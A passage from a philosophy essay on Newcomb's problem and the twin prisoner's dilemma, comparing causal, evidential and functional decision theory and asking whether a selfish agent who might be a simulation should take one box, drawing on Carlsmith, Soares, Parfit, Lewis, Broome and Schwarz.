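Carlsmith also doubts that a predictor needs to simulate you. It might look at your genes, observe many people similar to you, or use some unknown method. If its method doesn't create an instance that you might be, then *s* is zero, and CDT recommends taking both boxes however much you care about copies, because there is no copy to care about.

Neal and Aaronson both hold that reliable prediction requires simulating you. Neal adds that if the brain relies on quantum effects, even simulation might be impossible, because nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing it.

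Even if they are right about near-perfect prediction, a genetic test that was right 60% of the time would be enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. Under EDT, taking one box would be worth $600,000 and taking both would be worth $401,000, as long as your choice was still evidence about your genes when you made it.

That condition may fail. Suppose the gene works by giving people an inclination to take both boxes. Once you have noticed whether you have the inclination, you may learn nothing more about the gene from your choice, and EDT will then recommend taking both boxes too. (Philosophers call this the *tickle defence* of EDT, the "tickle" being the felt inclination.) FDT would presumably also recommend both boxes, since the gene, like the lesion in the smoking problem, doesn't compute your decision. The genetic version is therefore a weaker objection to CDT than the twin dilemma, because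 CDT's rivals may also recommend taking both boxes.

A predictor that observes people similar to you is a more promising counterexample. If these people reason as you do, your choice may be good evidence of theirs even after you have examined your own motives. The simulation argument doesn't apply, because you know you aren't one of them.

Carlsmith concedes that one of his reasons for one-boxing works best with very detailed prediction. He imagines practising with Monopoly money, choosing on a whim or spinning round with his eyes closed, and finding the opaque box full every time he takes it alone. After enough practice, he would feel that he could decide what was in the box. A predictor that relied on a genetic test would soon guess wrong in these practice rounds. But he points out that a predictor might be accurate only when real money is at stake, and that you should then care about its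 accuracy in those cases.

| Case | Might you be the copy, or whatever the prediction is based on? | CDT, caring equally about all instances | CDT, selfish | EDT, selfish, if the correlation is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation in an identical room | Yes | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Simulation in a red hat, and yours is blue | No | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Genes, or observation of similar people | No | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
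| Twin in an identical room | Yes | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Twin in a red hat, and yours is blue | No | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

The simulation argument supports one-boxing only in the first row. In the last two rows, a causal agent who cares about its twin cooperates out of ordinary generosity.

### Might you be the prediction itself?

Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to extend the argument to predictors who don't simulate anyone. Perhaps you should think you might be the prediction, an entity in the predictor's mind. They reason that whether you identify with something should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions. If a prediction will always match what you do, you should perhaps treat it as an exact copy of you.

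They also have a rule for things that match you less closely. It gives you some credence of being each thing whose behaviour depends on your policy, with more credence for things that act more often or respond more strongly to changes in it. The rule allows some freedom in setting the credences. For a predictor with accuracy *q*, one permitted choice is a credence of ½ that you are the prediction. If you are, taking one box raises the chance that the box is full from 1 − *q* to *q*. An agent who wants the real agent to have the money then values one box over two by

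½[(2*q* − 1)M − K].

For the genetic test that is right 60% of the time, this is $99,500. Taking one box is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005, which is also the threshold under EDT. So on this proposal CDT recommends taking one box even without a simulation, provided you can believe that you might be a prediction based on a genetic test. That is hard to believe, because you can see two boxes in front of you and a prediction of that kind can't see anything.

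Even if you believed the proposal, it wouldn't help if you were selfish. Like the simulated agent, a prediction can't spend money, so you would again expect to lose $500 by taking one box. With the genetic test, *w* would have to be above 0.005 for you to take one box. The simulated agent at least resembles a person who might care about someone else, but it is unclear what it would mean for a prediction to care about the person it predicts.

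Cooper and colleagues also consider agents who know who they are. They point out that if twins in a prisoner's dilemma have shoes of different colours, and each gives no credence to being the other, CDT may fail to recommend the best policy. They therefore allow an agent to give credence to positions that conflict with what it observes. For example, an agent in a blue hat could give a credence of ½ to being the twin in the red hat.

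Suppose it does, and wants the money to go to the twin in the blue hat, whether or not it is that twin. Cooperating gains that twin $1,000,000 if the agent is wearing the red hat and costs that twin $1,000 if the agent is wearing the blue one. The expected gain is $499,500, so the agent cooperates. But if the agent wants the money for itself, whichever twin it is, cooperating costs it $1,000 in both cases, so it defects. The same difficulty arose with Dorothea and Theodora.

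The proposal therefore has a different weakness in each version of the twin dilemma. If the rooms are identical, you can reasonably think you might be either twin, but you can describe the twin you want to benefit only as "me", which refers to a different twin in each room. If the hats differ, you can say you want the money to go to the twin in the blue hat, but you can see that you are wearing it, so you know which twin you are.

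## Is there a fact about which instance is you?

Carlsmith's selfish agent wants the money for itself, so "itself" has to refer to only one of the two instances. Nate Soares, who proposed FDT with Yudkowsky, argues in his notes on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) that there is no fact about which instance is you while both are in identical rooms. If he is right, the simulated agent isn't a separate person who will miss out on the million.

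### One person in two rooms

Suppose two physical copies of you are in rooms so alike that both copies will observe the same things. Soares thinks both copies are you. In his view, you are "the pattern, not the meat", and "you" refers to everything that has your pattern and has seen what you have seen. The copies become different people only when they observe different things.

Soares guesses, with some confidence, that having two exact copies is the same kind of situation as being about to look at a coin in a quantum superposition of heads and tails. When you look, you will split into someone who sees heads and someone who sees tails. Before you look, it makes no sense to ask which of them you are, because they share a past and haven't yet separated.

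In the simulation version of Newcomb's problem, the real agent sees everything that its perfect copy sees before the simulation ends. Their experiences first differ when the real agent opens the box. On Soares's view, the simulated agent therefore never becomes a separate person. Carlsmith imagines that to this agent "the world is dust and ashes", because the simulation is about to end. But if both instances are you, you also exist in the room where you will open the box, so the million is in your own future and you can want it for purely selfish reasons.

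If the simulations and the real agent are all you, extra simulations don't make one-boxing less valuable, though they do for a selfish evidential agent who might be any one of the instances. With 999 simulations that all end without any experiences of their own, you can still expect the full $1,000,000 from taking one box, or $1,000 from taking both.

On Soares's view, you benefit if any instance of you gets the money, and when you act, you act in both rooms. An agent could accept either claim without the other. The next table shows how much the agent would expect to gain from taking one box instead of two, with a perfect copy and *s* = ½.

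| | It acts in one room only | It acts in both rooms |
|---|---|---|
| It benefits only if this instance gets the money | −$500 | $499,500 |
| It benefits if either instance gets the money | $499,500 | $999,000 |

The only agent who takes two boxes is the one who rejects both claims, Carlsmith's selfish causal agent. An agent who accepts the claim about action will one-box, even if selfish about this instance. But CDT normally treats the two instances' choices as separate events, so anyone defending CDT in its usual form needs the claim about money.

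A causal decision theorist could instead count the movements of both bodies as a single act. CDT would then also recommend cooperating with an exact twin. But if one twin has a blue hat and the other a red one, they have observed different things. That makes them two people even by Soares's standard, so CDT would again recommend defecting.

### The person and the decision procedure

Soares handles such cases by distinguishing a whole person from the procedure they use to decide. He imagines a predictor called Omicron that can't foresee what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily foresee whether you will take one box. To predict your choice, Omicron only has to work out what your decision procedure recommends in a simple problem, and it runs the procedure in doing so.

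Soares therefore doesn't think that he, as a whole person, controls the past. His decision procedure controls what happens after each place where it runs, and some of those places may be in his past. He compares this to two calculations. You use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and place a bet based on the answer. Later, he uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, which involves the same check. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet. A person in front of the boxes is like the longer calculation, since choosing a box is only part of what goes on in that person.

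Carlsmith replied that this would probably still feel magical to him, because he identifies with his full self. If a squid-person ten light years away ran his decision procedure, he would feel that "I" was controlling "something else". Soares asked him to imagine the two of them playing a stag hunt, a game in which the players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Each would do the same short calculation and hunt the stag, and neither would be controlling the other. Soares conceded that their disagreement might just be about how to define "you".

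The distinction limits how far his view can be used against selfishness. If Omicron has run only the decision procedure, which can't spend money, then only one person could get the money, and that person knows what "for myself" means. A selfish causal agent facing Omicron therefore takes both boxes. The reply that "myself" doesn't single anyone out works only if the predictor copies the whole person.

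Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm that its instances carry out, because a policy determines which instances exist as well as what they do. With transparent boxes, for example, a policy of taking both can mean that no real instance ever sees a full box. But it is hard to be selfish on behalf of an algorithm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers someone with many replicas. He thinks she could not regard herself as the type they all belong to, because a type is an abstract entity, like a number. It can't love anyone, and it would survive the destruction of the universe. This is an objection to Soares's slogan about the pattern, but not to his more careful statement that "you" refers to several concrete instances at once.

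### Are exact copies one person?

In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit distinguishes being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls, for example, can be exactly alike and still be two balls. The real and simulated agents also seem to be exactly alike but not the same agent, because they exist in different places, perhaps on different days, and their choices have different effects.

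The comparison with the coin doesn't avoid this problem. Before you look at the coin, there is roughly one physical configuration, which will later become two, whereas after the scan there are already two. Treating those two as not yet separated assumes that only a difference in what they observe can separate people, which is the point the two sides disagree about.

Soares argues that once you know all the physical facts, there is nothing left to learn about which copy is you. Lewis's example of two gods suggests otherwise, since they know every fact about their world but not which god they are. Elga also assumes that Dr. Evil can be wrong about whether he is the duplicate. The Dr. Evil case doesn't settle the matter, because he should surrender on either view. On Elga's view he may be the one who faces torture, and on Soares's view the torture is in one of his futures.

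One reader of the notes accepted Soares's view for making decisions but not for survival. This reader would hate to be killed and instantly replaced by an exact copy, because the copy wouldn't continue the same stream of consciousness. Another reader answered that the universe might be vanishing and reappearing many times a second without anyone noticing, just as characters in a film can't notice the gaps between frames. This second reader argued that only memory makes a life feel continuous, and that the copy would have the same memories.

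This is a good argument that no experience could reveal the difference, but it doesn't show that caring about the difference is a mistake. People care about things they could never detect. For example, someone may want a friend's praise to be sincere even if they would never find out that it wasn't.

### Concern for someone you will not become

Parfit comes close to Soares's practical conclusion while accepting that a person and a replica can be two people. He imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that both resulting people have his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason why he should be one and not the other, so he thinks the best description is that he is neither. But if only one half had survived, he would have regarded that as survival, so he thinks it would be absurd to regard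 the survival of both halves as death.

Parfit concludes that *Relation R*, rather than identity, is what matters when we care about our own future. Relation R consists of direct psychological links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, and overlapping chains of such links. He thinks these links matter just as much if a machine produces them as if a brain does.

Parfit's Branch-Line Case resembles the simulated agent's situation. In it, a scanner on Earth records Parfit's body and brain, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. The scanner damages his heart, so he will die within days, while the replica will live another forty years. Parfit grants that the replica seems clearly to be someone else, since it feels nothing when he pinches himself. He still thinks his relation to the replica contains almost everything that matters in survival.

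In a later discussion (Parfit 1987), Parfit's replica assures him that it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. That might console someone who cared about the children and the book but not about replicas. It is harder to console a simulated agent with Newcomb's million, because the real agent may spend it entirely on himself.

Relation R connects each instance to the person the predictor scanned, but it doesn't run directly from the simulated agent in its room to the real one. The real agent will remember standing in front of the boxes, and those memories will match the simulated agent's experiences perfectly, but they come from the real agent's own time in the room. Even if Relation R can have any cause, a memory of an experience has to come from that experience somehow. The replica on Mars is likewise continuous with Parfit as he was when he pressed the button,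 and not with the dying man on the intercom. Parfit says the dying man must direct his concern back to the point of division and then forward along the other line. He admits that this is hard to do, and that his view is hardest to believe in cases like this one.

To make it more believable, he describes a sleeping pill he had taken. It let him stay awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half hour he had to treat his later self almost like another person. If he solved a problem, he had to write down the solution. He once found such a letter under his razor.

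Suppose you could sign a form in such a half hour that would put a million dollars in your account. A selfish person would sign it, even though they wouldn't remember doing so. If the same person wouldn't take one box to get the real agent a million, it's probably because the real agent has a different body. Parfit thinks it may be reasonable to care a little about keeping the same body, as someone might prefer their own wedding ring to an exact duplicate, but that it would be irrational to care a great deal.

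A mild preference of this kind would make *w* slightly less than 1, still far higher than a causal agent needs to take one box in the usual version. But if the transparent box held $900,000, even a 15% discount for the wrong body would lead the agent to take both boxes.

The length of the simulation matters too. Parfit thinks that ten minutes of overlap make almost no difference, but that if he and a replica had lived separately for forty years, his relation to it would be much less valuable than ordinary survival. On Soares's view, even forty years would make no difference if both instances had observed exactly the same things. Parfit's replica has led its own life, so Parfit might have made an exception for instances that had observed the same things.

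### Lewis on people who share a past

Lewis accepted that Relation R matters but wanted to keep the ordinary belief that identity matters too. In "Survival and Identity", he treated people as made up of short-lived stages, as a train is made up of cars. On this view, if someone is going to divide, there are two people all along, who share their stages up to the division. One of them, C1, dies soon afterwards, and the other, C2, lives for many years. In the simulation version, C1 ends with the simulation and C2 collects the money.

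In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objected that this gives C1 the wrong kind of survival. C1's early stages stand in Relation R to stages in the distant future, but those later stages belong to C2, whose survival would not satisfy C1's desire to survive.

Lewis (1983) replied in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that C1 couldn't have had such a desire before the division. A shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't want one thing for C1 and another for C2. If it knows about the division, it can have only a plural desire, which may be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Lewis illustrates the weak desire with a form of insurance from a Justin Leiber novel. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you have a fatal accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If this would more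 or less satisfy your desire to survive, your desire is mainly the weak one.

The same distinction applies to money. An agent who wants at least one of the two people to get the million has a reason to take one box. Wanting both of them to get it gives the agent no reason to prefer either option, because the simulation ends up with nothing either way.

But Lewis's reply covers only the time before the scan. The agent who considers on Monday whether to commit is thinking for both people. Once they are in their rooms, there are two stages, and each has its own thought, even if the thoughts are exactly alike. Lewis's argument doesn't prevent either stage from wanting the money only for the person that stage belongs to. To extend the argument to the rooms, we would again need Soares's claim that exact copies are one person.

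### Does concern have to follow identity?

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether the real agent is "you". Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that philosophers exaggerate how much practical concern depends on identity. On this view, we plan for the future because of other, more important relations to our future selves, not because one of the people in it will be us. Martin (2008), in *What really matters*, claims that many people's special concern for their own future derives from something else.

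If that is true of the agent, the simulated instance may have a reason to help the real one even if it doesn't think it will become the real one. Someone who wants the million to finish a symphony is not selfish in Carlsmith's sense, and should be glad for the real agent to have it because the real agent will finish the same symphony.

Other views give the simulated agent less reason to care. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's view that you are essentially your brain, and that its continued existence is what matters to you. On this view, the simulated agent has no selfish interest in what happens to a brain in another room. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters, but thinks what matters is a single continuing life. After the scan, neither instance would seem to have one. If so, the view has the awkward result that a person could lose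 what matters in survival because a computer ran a copy of them for a few minutes.

Ehring (2021) goes furthest, arguing in *What Matters in Survival* that no relation to a future person gives you a basic reason for selfish concern about them. If so, the simulated agent has no basic selfish reason to care about the million, and the real agent has none to care about the person who will later spend the extra thousand. This undermines the selfish case for taking both boxes as much as the selfish case for taking one.

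*Conativism about Personal Identity*, by Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, surveys views that make personal identity depend partly on desires, behaviour and conventions. On these views, an agent that cared about the real agent might count as someone who will get the million, while one that cared only about the present instance might not. Telling the second agent to care about the real agent because of who it is would be circular, since who it is would depend partly on what it cares about.

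### The case for caring only about this instance

A defender of indexical selfishness can appeal to how the word "I" works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on indexicals, "I" always refers automatically to whoever is speaking, even if the speaker doesn't know who or where they are. Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, has a clear desire to get out himself, even though he doesn't know which library he is in. Similarly, each instance can want the money to come to wherever this thinking is happening.

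The same thinking happens in two places, the simulation and the real world. In the simulation it will soon stop, and no later experience will continue it. The real agent will enjoy the million but will remember nothing from the simulated agent's experience. The simulated agent can understand all this, agree that the real agent is exactly like it, and still not want to benefit that agent.

Soares might answer that "I" can cover the instances in both rooms. The same encyclopedia article points out that "here" always includes the speaker's location but can take in a larger or smaller area around it, and perhaps "I" is flexible in a similar way. But an agent that can use "I" broadly doesn't have to, and a selfish agent can use "this instance" for the narrower meaning.

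An agent that can't tell which room it is in can also act on this preference, taking both boxes under CDT and one box under EDT. The preference is therefore definite enough to use, although it doesn't settle which decision theory the agent should apply to it.

The agent's selfishness does have to be very narrow. If the agent wants the money for the body it remembers having, both instances will want the real agent to get it, because the scan gave the simulation memories of the original body. If the agent cares only about its present stream of consciousness, it is like what Nagel calls a *day-person*, for whom falling asleep is death. A real agent of that kind would have little use for $1,000 unless it could spend the money before falling asleep.

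Carlsmith's result requires an agent who cares about the person who wakes up tomorrow in the same body but not about an exact copy in another room. The continued existence of a particular brain or computer process could mark that boundary. Parfit replies that a brain matters only because it carries a person's psychology, so an exact duplicate should be just as good. The selfish agent can answer that it values this brain or process for its own sake, as most people value a wedding ring, but far more. Such a strong attachment is unusual but consistent, and it determines which outcomes the agent prefers in either room. Parfit would still call it irrational, but whether a decision theory is entitled to criticise a preference is a separate question.

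## Does the objection fault the utility function or the decision theory?

Carlsmith expected some readers to reply that the simulated agent ought to care about the real one. He answers that caring only about yourself seems consistent and easy to understand, so the simulated agent isn't obviously making a mistake. If it is, he argues, the mistake is in its utility function and not in taking two boxes, and decision theorists don't usually object to utility functions. He grants that agents who care about their copies can one-box under CDT, but asks what CDT can offer agents who don't.

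### The argument in steps

As a case against CDT, the objection needs four premises.

1. An agent can consistently care about its own instance and no other.
2. CDT recommends that such an agent take both boxes, even if it might be the simulation.
3. A decision theory has to advise agents on the preferences they have, so its defenders can't dismiss a case by saying that the agent should have wanted something else.
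4. Such an agent should take one box.

It follows that CDT gives some agents bad advice in Newcomb's problem, and that the simulation argument doesn't rescue it.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, because the agent ranks outcomes by how much money its own instance gets, and such a ranking can't be cyclic. Dai showed that the agent would have wanted different preferences before the scan, which makes its preferences unstable over time but not inconsistent at any one moment. Premise 2 follows from the algebra for any agent that isn't certain it is simulated, as long as the simulated agent has nothing of its own at stake.

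The objection depends mostly on premise 4, which the selfish case does little to support. Someone who thinks two-boxing is correct can accept the other three premises and see no problem for CDT. Carlsmith bases his support for one-boxing on other cases, mainly the practice rounds with Monopoly money and the twins. Although he rejects CDT, he isn't especially attached to one-boxing as the only rational choice in Newcomb's problem, and he allows that two-boxing is rational in one sense of the word. He is much more confident that defecting against an exact twin is a mistake.

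This is in some tension with one of Carlsmith's reasons for premise 1. He leans towards *anti-realism* about norms, the view that no facts independent of us settle what anyone ought to do or want, and he points out that anti-realists can care about whatever they like. But if nothing makes it wrong to ignore your copies, it is unclear what makes it wrong to choose by CDT. To get from selfishness to a fault in CDT, he has to hold that agents are free to choose their ends but open to criticism for how they pursue them. Many philosophers accept this, but it doesn't follow from anti-realism alone.

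### What the selfish agent refutes

Three different claims about CDT are easy to run together here.

| Claim | Effect of the selfishness objection |
|---|---|
| CDT permits one-boxing for some utility functions | None. Agents who care enough about the real agent's money still take one box. |
| CDT recommends one box to everyone who wants the money | Refuted. The selfish agent wants the money, and CDT recommends two boxes to it. |
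| A selfish agent who takes both boxes makes a mistake | Not established. The objection assumes this as premise 4. |

Someone who cares about the real agent and wants to know what to do in front of the boxes needs only the claim that CDT permits one-boxing for some utility functions. Aaronson could rely on that claim to take his million while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. But someone who wants to show that Newcomb's problem doesn't threaten CDT has to show that CDT recommends one-boxing to everyone who wants the money, and a single selfish agent is a counterexample to that.

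A causal decision theorist who thinks two-boxing is correct never made that claim. Schwarz, for example, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's advice is wrong in every case where it departs from CDT. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but this doesn't persuade him that FDT's recommendations are correct. So he would accept that a selfish agent should take both boxes, and he would expect Carlsmith's result.

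The simulation argument needn't undermine Schwarz's position either. He writes that an agent who follows causal decision theory and cares about others would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is right if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone, because leaving the thousand dollars behind would then help nobody. If the predictor does run a simulation, the agent might be able to help someone by taking one box, and a two-boxer can agree that it should.

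In Schwarz's version of the twin dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Causal agents who care only about themselves both confess. Schwarz's remedy is to "tweak the agents' utility function". If Twinky minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, he says, staying silent becomes the dominant option.

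With these sentences it is dominant only in the weak sense. If the clone confesses, the two of them serve ten years in total whatever Twinky does. Let *w* be the weight she gives to a year of the clone's sentence, and *c* the probability that the clone stays silent. Her gain from staying silent, measured in years, is

*c*(9*w* − 1) − 5(1 − *c*)(1 − *w*).

At *w* = 1 this is 8*c*, which is never negative. At *w* = 0.9 she stays silent only if she thinks there is at least about a 7% chance that her clone will, and if she is sure the clone will confess, she confesses too. So the remedy works reliably only if the twins care about each other fully or already trust each other somewhat.

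A critic replied that this solves a different problem, like a chess program that wins by redefining which positions count as wins. Schwarz agreed that it changes the problem and said that was his point. He was asking what kind of agent someone should build to do well in a world like ours, and a builder can choose the agent's values as well as its decision theory. Carlsmith is asking what an agent should do given the values it already has. Building a caring agent is a sensible answer to Schwarz's question, but it doesn't tell a selfish agent what to do.

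### Why the utilities have to stay fixed

The next table shows what CDT and EDT recommend if the predictor runs one perfect simulation and the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Each figure is the advantage of the recommended choice over the other.

| What the agent cares about | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Its own instance only | Both boxes, by $500 | One box, by $499,500 |
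| The real agent's money | One box, by $499,500 | One box, by $999,000 |

Each row compares two theories for the same agent, and each column compares two agents under the same theory. The simulation argument gets CDT to one-box by moving down the CDT column, from the selfish agent to the caring one. The caring causal agent and the selfish evidential agent favor one-boxing by the same margin, but they want different things, so their agreement doesn't show that CDT matches EDT for the same agent.

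Changing the agent's utility function can also make EDT recommend two-boxing. Suppose the transparent box is a family heirloom, and the agent values the box itself at more than $999,000. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, even with a perfect predictor. This doesn't show that EDT endorses two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the agent no longer faces that problem. A causal decision theorist who adds concern for copies to justify one-boxing has to explain why that change is different.

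The table also shows that the two theories disagree only about the selfish agent, so only that case can count for one theory against the other. If the agent cares about the real agent's money, both theories recommend one box. A defender of CDT can fairly say that it gives one-boxers the answer they want for the caring agent, but a theory meant for all agents has to be right about the selfish one too.

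### Can a decision theory criticise what an agent wants?

Everything so far has assumed premise 3, which goes back to David Hume. Hume thought it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, or to ruin yourself to save a stranger from the slightest discomfort. On this view, reason neither requires nor forbids the simulated agent to care about the real one.

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) separates two versions of the view. An extreme Humean thinks no preferences are irrational. A moderate Humean thinks no single preference is irrational, but some combinations are. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C shouldn't prefer C to A, a requirement called *transitivity*. Moderate Humeans also think preferences about means should fit preferences about ends. If you prefer what A will bring about to what B will bring about, and don't otherwise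 care which you do, it is irrational to prefer B.

Defenders of CDT and EDT interpret that second requirement differently. The phrase "bring about" favours CDT, and an evidential decision theorist would instead refer to what each act is evidence for. So a moderate Humean can say that a selfish two-boxer chooses badly without criticising the selfishness, which is the asymmetry Carlsmith needs.

The standard theorems of decision theory fit the moderate view. A *representation theorem* shows that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes one by Leonard Savage and another by Ethan Bolker. Bolker's is for Richard Jeffrey's formula, which weights outcomes by their probability given the act, as EDT does. James Joyce proved one for CDT. The conditions concern how an agent's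 preferences fit together and do not specify whom the agent should care about.

One of Savage's conditions, *State Neutrality*, requires us to take the agent's selfishness into account. It means, roughly, that an outcome must be equally good in every state of the world where it occurs. If you like lemonade better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome and has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". In the simulation version, "the real agent gets a million" is too coarse for a selfish agent, because the outcome must also specify whether the money comes to "me".

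### Broome on when two outcomes differ

Broome thinks that the moderate position collapses. Mamou (2018), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, reconstructs the argument, which uses the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to staying at home, but when offered a choice between Rome and staying at home, he stays at home. His preferences are circular, so they seem irrational.

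Maurice has an explanation. If he turns down a mountaineering trip to stay at home, he will look like a coward, but he won't if he turns down Rome. He therefore counts staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on what he turned down. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

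This seems fair enough, but anyone with circular preferences can defend them in the same way. If agents may distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity rules nothing out. Broome sees two ways to prevent this. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to let agents draw any distinctions they want, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference doesn't justify a preference. Both limit what a rational agent may prefer, which a Humean can't accept.

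A defender of CDT could use this against the selfish agent. If the difference between "I get the million" and "my exact copy gets the million" doesn't justify preferring one to the other, a rational agent would value the two equally. CDT would then recommend taking one box and cooperating with an exact twin. There would also be a principled reason to dismiss the selfish agent's preferences, so premise 3 would be false.

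It is hard to show that the difference doesn't matter. The difference between receiving money and watching someone else receive it is a very ordinary reason for a preference, and on most views an exact copy is still someone else. Parfit's view that identity isn't what matters would help. But CDT doesn't specify when differences justify preferences, so the principle would also have to come from outside it. The agent's choice to take one box would then depend mostly on a theory of rational desire.

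Mamou thinks that Broome's argument uses decision theory to settle how a problem should be described, which has to be done before the theory is applied. Anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description already includes everything the agent cares about. If Maurice says that three outcomes cover everything he cares about, his preferences are irrational, and if he says that it takes four, they aren't. He can't say both, and he can't use decision theory to find out which description is accurate. Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to represent decision problems, because if people used the same theory to judge both the description and the choice, an agent who chose badly could always blame the description, and nobody could tell where the mistake was.

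On this account, premise 3 allows criticism of an agent's preferences, but only before the decision theory is applied. Once Carlsmith has stipulated an agent that cares only about itself, and everyone has accepted that description, a defender of CDT can't add concern for the real agent just because the verdict is unwelcome. Mamou admits that someone could still argue, at the earlier stage, that some preferences are irrational even if they are fully coherent.

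### Future Tuesdays

*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) quotes Parfit's famous candidate for such a preference from *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except future Tuesdays. He would rather face great suffering on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when a Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone. His preferences can satisfy every axiom of decision theory, but they seem irrational because the distinction between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary.

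Sharon Street has defended the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses her point that, if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier selves will try to ensure that his Tuesday self suffers, and his Tuesday self will regret what they arranged. This makes the example less simple than it first appears, because the man is more like several people with conflicting preferences than one person with a strange preference.

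The selfish agent's instances are in a similar position. They want different things, although neither can observe anything that tells them apart. But they differ in who will get the money, and people distinguish between themselves and others on that basis all the time, so the distinction isn't arbitrary in the way a day of the week is. If ignoring a copy's interests is irrational, it must be because the copy is so similar to the agent, not because distinguishing between oneself and others is irrational in itself.

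Suppose the critics are right and both preferences are irrational. The man still has to book his operation, and Tuesday is the best day by his own preferences. CDT and EDT both recommend it. Perhaps he should change his preferences, but if he can't, it would be odd to say that some other day is the best choice for someone with his preferences. Likewise, even if indexical selfishness is irrational, we can still ask which choice serves a selfish agent best, and CDT and EDT give different answers.

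A stricter critic could say that the only rational advice for people with irrational preferences is to get rid of them. Selfish two-boxing would then no longer count against CDT, but it wouldn't count in its favour either, since the critic would have excluded the only row of the table where the two theories disagree.

### Changing the utilities until the theory fits

Decision theorists sometimes redescribe an agent's outcomes to save a theory. The best-known case is the Allais paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you draw one of 100 tickets.

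| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No utility function for money allows both, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34*u*(2,400) to be greater than 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. One response is that getting nothing is worse in L1, because you could have had $2,400 for certain and will regret passing it up. If we describe that outcome as "$0 and regret", a utility function can allow both preferences.

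The regret may well be real, but outcomes can be redescribed in the same way whenever someone violates the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to respond. We can limit which redescriptions count, either by asking which differences it is reasonable to care about or by looking for the simplest account that fits all of an agent's preferences. Or we can accept that every set of preferences fits, and treat expected utility theory as a way of organising what we know about people rather than a standard they should meet. Someone who takes the second course can make CDT fit any choice of boxes. But CDT then gives no particular answer to Newcomb's problem, so they can't say it gives the right one.

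The forum post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* shows how this can happen in a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, where you are dying in the desert and a perfect predictor will rescue you only if it predicts that you will pay it a cent afterwards. Once you are safe, paying gains you nothing. Two explanations fit a survivor who pays anyway. The survivor may value the predictor's having the cent and choose by ordinary decision theory, or may care only about itself and use a decision theory that recommends paying. The post prefers the second explanation because it doesn't require assuming that the survivor cares about the predictor for the predictor's own sake.

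One commenter preferred to leave decision theory alone and adjust the utilities. On this account, evolution made people dislike breaking promises and made them bad at lying. A driver can tell from the hitchhiker's manner that the promise is sincere, and the hitchhiker later pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money. This is a believable explanation of how human hitchhikers behave, and probably a better one than a special decision theory. But in the post's version the hitchhiker and the predictor never communicate, so there is no promise to break. The commenter would need to add another motive, such as gratitude, and perhaps a different one for the next version of the problem.

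The same commenter defined utility as whatever a person's decision making maximises. Another reader objected that defining a thing doesn't show that it exists. Also, if a defender of CDT uses the definition to infer the agent's utilities from its choice of boxes, and then uses those utilities to explain the choice, whatever the agent does will confirm the theory.

Concern for the real agent need not be empty in this way, because genuine concern should affect other choices too. Suppose one agent follows CDT and values a dollar for another instance at 50 cents, while a second agent follows EDT and is selfish. Both take one box in the usual version, but they would respond differently to other offers. In the last row below, the agent can pay $1 to give $2,000 to another instance, which can spend the money and has no such choice to make.

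| Offer | CDT, valuing another's dollar at 50 cents | EDT, selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Usual boxes, in identical rooms | One box | One box |
| $900,000 in the transparent box | Both boxes | One box |
| Pay $1 so that another instance gets $2,000 | Pays | Keeps the dollar |

A defender of CDT who attributes one-boxing to concern for other instances is therefore making a testable claim, as long as they use the same weight in every row rather than setting a new one for each offer. An agent who refuses to pay the dollar doesn't care enough about other instances for CDT to recommend one-boxing, even in the usual version.

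### Whose money does Newcomb's problem count?

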